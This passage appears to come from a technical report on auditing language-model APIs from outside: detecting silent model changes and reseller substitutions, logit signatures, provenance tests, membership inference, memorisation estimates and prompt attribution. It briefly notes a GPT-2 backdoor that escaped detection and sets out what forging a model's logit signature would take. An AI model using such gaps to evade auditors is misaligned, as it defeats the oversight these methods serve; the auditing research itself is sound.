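Score-based methods lost some of their price advantage over text-only methods in 2026. B3IT, a text-only method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, looks for prompts after which two tokens tie as the most likely. At a temperature near zero, a model nearly always picks its top token, so most prompts give the same answer every time, even after a small change to the model. When two tokens tie, a small change determines which one appears. If their logits are equal and the temperature is 0.001, each appears half the time. Raising one logit by 0.01 makes that token appear 99.995% of the time.

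Rounding of logits and variation between requests create many exact ties, which would otherwise almost never happen. The auditor finds them by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then sampled each of five of these prompts 50 times as a reference, and three times at every later check.

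On an extended version of the same benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. It was nearly as accurate as logprob tracking. It costs more because it sends 15 one-token requests an hour instead of one, but the price is still low enough for most auditors. When the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, they found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

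B3IT instead needs a temperature at or near zero. OpenAI does not offer this setting on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects it for recent Claude models. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor could not see the first token the model produced. Auditors can use neither method on some flagship models.

### Is it the advertised model?

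Many customers use models through resellers, who can save money by passing requests to a cheaper model than the one they advertise. If both the reseller and the developer return scores, the auditor can use logprob tracking to compare the two endpoints, since the test works for any two batches of replies.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several ways of detecting such substitutions. One was to check log-probabilities against those of a trusted copy, allowing for the usual variation between servers. An official API that returns scores can also serve as the reference, so Cai, Shi and colleagues went too far when they argued that this method cannot work for proprietary models because the auditor has no copy to run. Their conclusion does hold in practice for models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose developer doesn't return scores.

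Text-only tests avoid this problem. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, samples many answers from each of two endpoints and compares them position by position. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues used, there are 25 prompts and each answer is 50 tokens long. The test statistic is, in essence,

$$D = \bar s_{AA} + \bar s_{BB} - 2\,\bar s_{AB}$$

where the first two terms are the average similarity between answers from the same endpoint, and the last is the average similarity between answers from different endpoints. If any two answers agree in 60% of positions, whichever endpoints they came from, D is 0. If answers from different endpoints agree in only 50%, D is 0.2. The low AUC in the table above comes from a benchmark of very small changes, and swapping a flagship for a budget model should be much easier to detect. A more serious weakness for this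 purpose is that an honest reseller may add a system prompt or use other sampling settings, which also changes the distribution of answers.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) describes a test designed to withstand such legitimate differences. It uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, because most models agree about well-known facts and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary between requests. A model answers some questions between these extremes consistently, often wrongly, and differently from other models. The auditor asks the official API for obscure names with numerical values, turns them into questions, and keeps those that get a stable answer under varied prompts and settings. On fresh queries, the reference models repeated their own answers to these questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

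The auditor then queries the official API again to estimate how often its answers change, and takes a cautious upper bound on that rate. Suppose the bound is 15% and a reseller's answers differ from the official ones on 40 of 100 questions. A genuine endpoint would differ that much in fewer than one in a million audits, so the auditor reports a mismatch. Across 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. However, 16 checks can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 17%, and a false alarm could lead to a wrongful accusation. On six real platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Once the auditor has prepared the questions, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

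Auditors can therefore catch a dishonest reseller without scores, though scores make it easier. Scores are probably still better for catching subtle changes, because a test that tolerates different system prompts and settings is unlikely to detect one step of fine-tuning.

Repeated audits accumulate false alarms. An auditor who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every hour should expect 438 of them a year. Sequential tests solve this by treating the audit as a series of fair bets. In Bortolato (2026), *Betting against the simulator*, the auditor starts with a notional wealth of 1 and mixes each real outcome with M outcomes simulated from the reference. A scoring rule, fixed before the real outcome arrives, divides a total of 100% among the M + 1 outcomes, and the auditor multiplies the wealth by M + 1 times the real outcome's share. With M = 3, a share of 40% multiplies it by 1.6 and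 a share of 10% by 0.4. If the real system matches the reference, the multiplier averages exactly 1, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every query and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

The guarantee holds even if the auditor chooses each prompt based on earlier answers, as long as the reference receives the same prompt. In an audit of a language-model API, choosing prompts this way cut the number of queries by up to 61%. But the result covers only the prompts the auditor sent. *Trust from afar* (2026) tested altered versions of GPT-2 and found that the choice of prompts mattered more for detection than the kind of alteration. One backdoor went undetected on every ordinary set of prompts.

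### Signatures that are hard to forge

If an interface returns scores for the whole vocabulary, a single generation step can identify the model. The subspace that contains a model's logits works as a signature, but a weak one, because an attacker who has mapped the subspace can invent scores that lie inside it. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) found a tighter constraint in nearly every current model, whose logits must lie on the surface of an ellipsoid within that subspace. Just before the final matrix multiplication, these models rescale their internal vectors to a fixed length, which places the vectors on a sphere. The steps that follow stretch, rotate and shift that sphere into the ellipsoid.

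Suppose a model's last step takes a two-dimensional vector of length 1, multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Every output (a, b) then satisfies (a/3)² + b² = 1. The point (1.8, 0.8) passes this test, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The point (1.8, 0.5) gives 0.61, so this last step did not produce it. For a real model, the auditor does the same in thousands of dimensions, by reversing the last step and checking whether the resulting vector has length 1.

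The researchers tried this on four open models after adjusting each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces. The outputs were always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The check even distinguished the finished OLMo 2 from the version saved just before it.

To forge the signature, an attacker must find the ellipsoid. With known methods, the number of score lists needed grows with the square of the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The attacker must then fit the ellipsoid, which takes 64 times as long when the width doubles. They extrapolated that this step would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model. Nobody has proved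 that a faster method is impossible.

The same difficulty keeps outside auditors from using the signature on closed models, because they cannot check scores against an ellipsoid they cannot find. The researchers suggest that the law could require companies to deposit the ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who could check the scores if a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied having produced it. Someone could still store genuine lists of scores and splice them into a false transcript, so the third party would also need to check that each list fits the text before it. Any change to the model's final layers alters the ellipsoid, so an auditor cannot use the signature to show that a model modified in this way descends from the original.

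### Does it descend from a known model?

Open-weight models often come with licence conditions, and a model fine-tuned from another can inherit its vulnerabilities. An auditor may therefore want to know whether a company's supposedly original model is a fine-tuned copy of another.

In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee (2026) asked how little access an auditor needs to tell whether one model descends from another. Their auditor does not control the prompts and has planted no markers in the original model, but sees one log-probability for each token. Across 182 model variants in six families, a simple comparison of sequence likelihoods separated descendants from similar models in the same family with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00. Without log-probabilities this signal disappeared, though comparing texts still worked when the auditor knew the prompts. The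 most limited kind of score access is therefore enough to screen for descent, even though it is almost no help in measuring a model's width.

The signal could not identify which specific derivative an API was serving or reconstruct a family tree, and it failed when a system prompt was written to mislead the auditor. Kim and Lee therefore recommend treating such evidence as "triage", using it to decide which models deserve a closer look but not as a basis for penalties.

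Similar behaviour is weak evidence that one model descends from another, because models trained separately on the same data can come to behave alike. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found independently trained models that resembled each other more than related models did. Their test instead uses the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, and a model memorises the texts it saw late slightly better than those it saw early. A fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. An independent model should not show it, even if it trained on the same texts, because they would have been shuffled into a different order.

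The auditor scores texts from the original's training data with the suspect model, then subtracts an unrelated model's scores because some texts are more predictable than others. The auditor then computes the rank correlation ρ between the result and the order in which the original was trained on the texts. The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. Its strength grows roughly as ρ√n, where n is the number of texts. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 texts give a p-value of about 0.16, which is too weak to be convincing, while a million give about 10⁻²³.

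Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had damaged, leaving them much worse at predicting ordinary text than their parent models. One OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after training on another 544 billion tokens. According to the test, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model supposedly trained on data without duplicates, was almost certainly trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

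These p-values are much stronger evidence than an AUC, because the random shuffle guarantees the false-alarm rate whatever the data contained. However, someone has to supply the training data in order, and few developers publish it. The researchers suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The suspect model's API must also score supplied text, which closed APIs seldom do. Liao and colleagues tried several besides OpenAI's, which either rejected requests for log-probabilities or returned nothing usable. But the test also gave low p-values when the researchers estimated each token's probability from a single text-only query, so scores make the test more efficient but aren't essential.

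Other text-only tests are more convenient but lack this guarantee. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic et al., 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by comparing their outputs against a baseline of unrelated models. On benchmarks with over 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the real derivations, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were real. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly but consistently, and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. It achieved an AUC of 0.967 over 770 pairs of models. The auditor needs the original's logits to choose the questions, but only text from the suspect.

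High accuracy figures like these warrant some suspicion until they hold up on new models. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried to recognise model families from the number of prompt tokens an API bills for. The method made no errors on 12 pairs of endpoints. Chen then kept the same threshold and tested 12 new pairs. Only six returned enough data to judge, and the method recognised just two of the four related pairs among them. Matching counts had shown that two models shared a tokenizer, but related models may use different ones.

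### Which model is the parent?

Most of these tests are symmetric, or show only that two models are related. In November 2026, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, used scores to recover the direction as well. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it gives to that task's examples, and its descendants inherit the increase. For models f and m and a task τ, the researchers compute

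$$\delta_\tau(f \to m) = \text{average over examples of } \tau \text{ of } \left(S_m - S_f\right)$$

where S is a model's average log-probability per token for the correct answer. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on French to get model A, then fine-tunes A on arithmetic to get model B. Compared with A, B has improved only at arithmetic. Compared with the base model, it has improved at both. Compared with B, A is worse at arithmetic. Only the step from a parent to its child should show a gain on exactly one task and little change on the rest. The method, TRACE-Edge, turns this into a weight for every ordered pair of models and finds the tree with the highest total weight.

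On 25 small family trees, Ogawa and colleagues' method picked the right parent 74% of the time when the auditor had the actual fine-tuning examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. This result is compatible with Kim and Lee's because their auditor could not choose which texts to score, whereas Ogawa and colleagues' auditor could. Ogawa and colleagues also assume that the auditor has access to every model in the tree and a list of every task used. They exclude merged models, which have two parents. An auditor investigating a secretive company would rarely have a full list of tasks.

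An auditor who had the weights could settle several of these questions directly. Comparing two parameter files shows whether they are identical and, if not, which layers differ, including changes too small for any score-based test to detect. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent model's parameters only a little, so closely related models have similar weights, and a misleading system prompt cannot hide the similarity. Even with the weights, it is harder to tell which of two related models came from the other. According to Ogawa and colleagues, a method called MoTHer links models whose weights are close, then infers which came first from the shape of the weights' distribution. The files also don't prove that a company's servers are running them. An auditor would need cryptographic or hardware proof of that, or would have to go back to comparing the API's answers with those of the model in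 the files.

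## Can scores show what a model was trained on?

An auditor can also ask whether a model trained on a given text, a task called membership inference. Authors ask this about their books, patients about their records, and researchers about the benchmark questions they use to test models. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. If a text appeared only once in training, scores are rarely enough to tell whether the model trained on it. They work much better for whole collections of texts and for passages that the model has memorised.

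### From a probable text to a likelihood ratio

Training makes a model's training texts more probable, so the simplest test computes a text's average log-probability per token:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The auditor calls the text a member of the training set if L exceeds some threshold. But L mostly measures how predictable the text is. A standard copyright notice gets a high score even from a model that wasn't trained on that copy, and an unusual poem may get a low score from a model that was trained on it.

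Several tests are meant to correct for this using only the target model. The zlib test compares the text's log-probability with its compressed size, which keeps repetitive text from being mistaken for training data. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20%. Min-K%++ also compares each token's score with the scores of the rest of the vocabulary at that position, so it needs more than one score per position.

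A reference model, which did not train on the text, gives a better correction. The auditor subtracts its score from the target's, and the text's general predictability largely cancels out. What remains may still be noise. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, which dates from 2022, measures that noise by training many reference models, half of them with the text and half without it. The auditor fits one bell curve to the scores from each half and computes

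$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(f(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(f(x))}$$

where f(x) is the target model's score for the text, and p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at that score. If models trained with a text score it around −2.40, models trained without it score it around −2.45, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05, then a target score of −2.38 gives a ratio of about 2.5. Such a score is 2.5 times as likely from a model that trained on the text. A cheaper "offline" version uses only models trained without the text.

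LiRA needs dozens or hundreds of models that resemble the target. No outside auditor could afford to train that many for a frontier model, so LiRA's main use is to show how well a nearly ideal test would do.

### Why early successes misled

Several early tests on language models reached AUCs of around 0.8. Their benchmarks mostly used a model's training cutoff to sort texts into training members and non-members. In WikiMIA, for example, the members were Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and the non-members were from after 2023. A program can often separate the two groups by looking for recent names and dates, without using the model.

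In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that such "blind" tests could beat the published attacks on their own benchmarks. They also pointed out two subtler problems: researchers who try to recreate a training set's sampling procedure seldom match it exactly, and two sets that look alike on average may still differ in their outliers, which are the texts flagged by a test designed to avoid false positives.

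Better benchmarks use training texts (members) and other texts (non-members) that are as similar as possible. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate version of an open model and compares the data it had already been trained on with the data it would be trained on next, since both come from the same distribution. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind test that only looked at which words each text contained then scored an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. The study ran 18 attacks on the open OLMo 2 models, which have between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Zlib, one of the simplest methods, had the best average AUC, at 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted AUCs by up to 0.42, which is more than enough to make a test that performs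 at chance appear highly accurate.

### How well the strongest test does

These poor results could mean that the tests were weak or that training leaves only weak traces. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues investigated this by running LiRA on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. They trained over 4,000 reference models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million examples, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

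In the main experiment, each model was trained on its data once, as is common in large training runs. The amount of data grew with the model's size according to a standard scaling rule. Each attack used 128 reference models.

| Parameters of the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
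| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data raised it much more. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over all the data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The AUC also exceeded 0.7 for one single-pass model, reaching 0.753. That model had 140 million parameters and was trained on about a million examples, far fewer than the scaling rule recommends.

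This is hard to extrapolate to frontier models. When Hayes and colleagues held the dataset fixed, larger models were easier to attack, but developers usually train larger models on more data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on a real training recipe. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. Their reference was the developer's released model, which was trained on the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents, a closer match than any real auditor would have.

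Training the model once on a document it had not seen before raised the probability of each token by about 2% relative to the document's held-out partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real. But the difference varied so much between pairs that the AUC was only 0.767, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members caught just 3.8% of members. Tests without a reference model all had AUCs within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. I think this is the best available estimate of what a single exposure reveals, though it comes from one small model.

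Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the auditor could detect 52% of StackExchange posts, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Repetition again made detection easier. At the same false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough because most repetition levels had only about 100 pairs. About 89% of the average effect remained after the developer's full post-training recipe, which taught the model to follow instructions.

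### Most flagged texts may be innocent

An auditor screens 10,000 texts, of which 1% are members (texts the model was trained on), using a test that catches 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 4.8% of the 104 flagged texts are members. If half of the texts had been members, about 83% of the flagged texts would have been members. A flag therefore means little unless the auditor has other grounds for suspicion, such as evidence that the company downloaded a particular archive.

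Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier evaluations of LiRA had hidden this problem. Those evaluations often assumed that half of all candidates were members and set the threshold using the target's true membership labels, which an outsider doesn't have. When the researchers set thresholds from reference models and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, the share of flags that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to much lower. The list of flagged records also changed a lot between training runs that differed only in random seed or minor details. They tested classifiers of images and shopping records, not language models, but the same arithmetic applies whenever members are rare.

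Fine-tuning data is easier to detect than pretraining data, because the dataset is small and the original model can serve as a reference. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) considers only the tokens that are hardest for the fine-tuned model to predict, and scores a text by the share of them to which that model gives a higher probability than the original does. If 16 of 20 hard tokens became more likely, the text scores 0.8. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on synthetic clinical notes, this method had an AUC of 0.735, against 0.675 for the older method of comparing the log-probabilities of whole texts. It identified 8.2% of the fine-tuning texts at a 1% false-positive rate, about three times as many as the older method, but the older method did better on film reviews. These gains are weak evidence about pretraining data, for which an auditor rarely has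 a matching reference model.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak signals from many texts can add up to strong evidence that a model was trained on the collection they belong to. A publisher, for example, may only need to prove that a company used its archive, not that it used a particular article. Dataset inference tests this by comparing the model's scores on the suspect collection with its scores on similar texts that it cannot have been trained on.

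The number of texts needed depends on d, the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. To detect real training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a one-sided test needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

pairs. Banaei and colleagues measured d = 0.71 with their nearly perfect reference, which gives 13 pairs. With a model retrained on the same data in a different order, the number rises only to 14. With the public version of OLMo 2 from before the final training stage, it is 87, which is still within reach of most publishers.

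The comparison texts have to come from the same population as the texts being tested, and this is where a real audit would most likely go wrong. In the OLMo 2 experiment, arXiv papers that the model had never seen also became more probable because it had trained on other arXiv papers. This shift was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a given paper in training. A test that compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts therefore wrongly reported training on the papers more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Unpublished drafts may be a good comparison for a novelist's published chapters, but only if editing hasn't changed the style much.

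One safeguard is to repeat the test on a model that certainly trained on neither collection. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this kind of "blind" model and counts only the accuracy above what the test achieves on it. The paper studies models for tables of data, but an auditor of a language model could do something similar with a model released before either collection existed.

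All these tests require an API that scores supplied text. For APIs that don't, *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates the probabilities from generated continuations. A tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can also provide evidence of a dataset without any queries to the model. Developers usually build its vocabulary by merging strings that occur often in the training data, and many publish it so that customers can check their bills. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens that would probably be missing if a given dataset had been left out. On tokenizers they trained themselves, with 200,000 tokens, the best method reached an AUC of 0.771. They note that OpenAI's tokenizers contain "davidjl", a string from a Reddit user's data. But a company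 can train its tokenizer and its model on different data, so this is indirect evidence about the model.

### Did the model see the benchmark?

A benchmark loses much of its value if the model has already trained on its questions. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, Oren and colleagues proposed a test for this that needs neither a reference model nor unseen questions. It uses the published order of the benchmark's questions.

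The auditor joins the questions in their published order and computes the log-probability of the whole sequence, then does the same for many random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model never saw the file, that order should tend to score no higher than the others. If it scores higher than all of 99 random orders, the p-value is 1 in 100. As with the training-order test for a model's descent, the random shuffling guarantees the false-alarm rate, however easy the questions are to predict.

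A clean result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the developer may have shuffled the questions before training, or trained on paraphrases or scattered copies. The test would then detect nothing even though the model had learned the answers.

### How likely is the model to reproduce a passage?

In copyright and privacy disputes, it may matter more whether the model can reproduce a text than whether the text was in the training data. Scores answer this directly. The auditor gives the model the start of a passage and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that follow:

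$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the model reproduces all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 0.99 per token, this rises to about 61%, and at 0.87 it falls to 0.1%. An auditor can calculate this in one pass through the text, without generating any samples. The calculation should use the product's sampling settings, since these change the probabilities.

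The usual text-only check generates a single continuation by always taking the most likely token, which can miss a great deal of memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model would reproduce exactly about once in seven attempts. The check misses this passage because its continuation differs slightly from the book.

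An exact match is itself too strict a standard, since a copy with one changed comma is still a copy. But adding up the probabilities of all near-copies is impossible. Replacing at most two of 50 tokens already allows over a trillion versions, and sampling would again take about 100,000 attempts for a total probability of 0.001. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues search for the likely ones instead:

1. The program starts from the first 50 tokens of the passage and finds the 40 most likely next tokens.
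2. It keeps the 20 most probable continuations so far, extends each by its 40 most likely next tokens, and again keeps the best 20.
3. After 50 steps, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations it found that are within five token edits of the original.

The sum is a lower bound, because the search may miss near-copies but never counts a false one. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the total was at least 72%, five times the probability of an exact copy. Among Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% had at least a 0.1% chance of being reproduced exactly, and 2.57% had at least that chance of being reproduced as near-copies. The usual text-only check for exact copies found 0.61%.

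To run the search through an API, an auditor would need one that lets them continue partial answers and see the 40 best scores at each step. APIs usually return at most 20. An auditor could run a narrower search within that limit, but it would take nearly 1,000 one-token requests per passage, and the results would apply to slightly different sampling settings.

### When reproduction proves training

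A model can also produce a sentence it never saw, if the sentence is predictable enough or the prompt contains it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare every suspect passage with similar passages from outside the training data. With N such controls, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

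A passage that scores higher than all 999 controls has a p-value of 0.001. This assumes that the passage and the controls would be equally likely to score high if the model had been trained on none of them.

A correct short continuation is poor evidence that a model was trained on a passage. Given the preceding 50 tokens, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages in its training data, but it also did so for about 1.84% of later passages it was not trained on. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the later passages was due to contamination.

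The researchers then tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, a collection in Llama's training data. They compared each with a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. The most probable 50-token passage in each newer book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the author. Passages with probabilities above the relevant threshold covered 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

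An auditor could not have found this from generated text alone. The passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, so the auditor would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Within 100,000 attempts, the auditor could expect to recover exact passages covering only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use "extractable" only for that smaller part and call the rest of what the scores revealed "memorised". The book results have no guaranteed false-alarm rate because each threshold is based on a single comparison book, but many passages exceeded their threshold by a factor of 100,000 or more.

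The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no memorisation, although it was in the same collection. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company left a text out. A model can also be very unlikely to reproduce a text it was trained on. In one of the models by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data were members, but even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to reproduce with 90% confidence.

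### What gradients and the training data would add

An auditor with the weights can score any text in full, which removes the main practical obstacle, and can also compute gradients. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) change the weights by one small step that makes a given answer less likely, then measure how much the model's scores and internal activations shift. A simple classifier uses these measurements to decide whether the answer was in the training data. The paper reports that this method clearly outperforms tests based on outputs.

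Their experiment doesn't show that the gain comes from membership, though. They fine-tuned the models on the members, while the non-members were either facts from after the models' training or deliberately false answers, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise false or unfamiliar statements. Jebreel and colleagues conclude from earlier research, mostly on other kinds of models, that access to the internals sometimes brings marginal gains, because a model's loss on a text is already the strongest single sign of membership. I don't expect gradients to make the single-document test reliable.

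Searching the training data would settle most disputes about membership without any of these statistics. To check that their non-members were unseen, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and removed 156 documents that they would otherwise have mislabelled. Shi and colleagues used an index of the same model's data to look for shared runs of 13 tokens. Both searches were possible because the developer publishes the data.

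Searching the training data would not settle every dispute. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and that a paraphrase may preserve sensitive information without matching the original. The parties would have to agree on how similar a copy must be to count. The auditor would also still need scores to learn how much of the text the model can reproduce. For a closed model, a search requires the company's cooperation or a legal right to inspect the data, along with some assurance that the company has handed over all of it.

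## Can scores explain which parts of an input drove an answer?

Attribution means assigning each part of an input a share of the responsibility for an output. The parts may be the sentences of a prompt, the documents an assistant retrieved or the fields of a patient's record. An auditor who cannot look inside the model has to do this by experiment. The auditor removes or changes a part, scores the original answer again, and records how far its log-odds move.

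Suppose an insurer's model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether to pay a claim. Part A of the prompt states that the policy covers floods, and part B states that a flood damaged the house. The auditor measures the log-odds of "yes" with both parts, with each part alone, and with neither.

| Parts in the prompt | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% |
| A only | 1 | 73% |
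| B only | 0 | 50% |
| A and B | 3 | 95% |

The model will usually write "yes" when given both parts and also when given A alone, so a single generated answer would probably not show that B matters. The four scores do show this, but there are several ways to convert them into a share for each part, and these methods give different results.

### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion removes one part at a time from the full prompt and credits that part with the drop in log-odds. Removing A lowers the log-odds from 3 to 0, so A gets 3. Removing B lowers them from 3 to 1, so B gets 2. These add up to 5, although the two parts together raised the log-odds by only 3, because occlusion double-counts the increase that requires both parts. It undercounts when parts are redundant. If either of two documents were enough to raise the log-odds to 3, removing just one would change nothing, so both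 would get 0.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, scores many altered prompts and fits a simple formula to the results. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, write the fit as

$$\min_w \sum_{k} \pi(z_k)\left(w \cdot z_k - v(z_k)\right)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

where z_k lists which parts altered prompt k contains (1 for present, 0 for absent), v is the score of the original answer, π sets how much each altered prompt counts, and R penalises complicated formulas. The fitted weights w are the attributions. Such a formula is called a local surrogate model, because it imitates the real model only near one prompt.

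With a constant term, no penalty and equal weight on all four rows of the table, the best fit assigns 2 to A and 1 to B. It misses every measured value by 0.5 because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce a boost that needs both parts. The result also depends on which altered prompts the auditor includes. Fitting only the three rows other than the empty prompt assigns 3 to A and 2 to B, as occlusion does.

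Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Each part gets its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts to an empty prompt:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here N is the set of all n parts, and S runs over every combination that leaves out part i. The insurance example has two possible orders. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 2. B adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after A, so its value is 1. The two values sum to 3, the total change.

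Researchers call this property completeness. It is attractive but proves little, since a split of 1.5 each would also add up to 3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with this property pass trivially when researchers use it to test faithfulness, meaning whether an attribution reflects what the model does.

Shapley values also don't show how the parts work together. A model in which A always added 2 and B always added 1 would get the same Shapley values as the insurer's model, though neither part would need the other. The Harsanyi interaction subtracts what the parts do alone from what they do together, which gives 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 for the insurer's model and 0 for the other one. The Shapley value splits that 2 equally between A and B. *SPEX* (2025) criticises LIME and Shapley values for leaving out interactions, and describes a method that searches for the few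 combinations with a large effect.

### How the number of queries grows

Occlusion needs one query per part, plus one for the full prompt. Exact Shapley values need a query for every combination of parts, so the number of queries doubles with each added part. Eight parts take 256 queries, 20 take about a million, and 98 take about 3 × 10²⁹.

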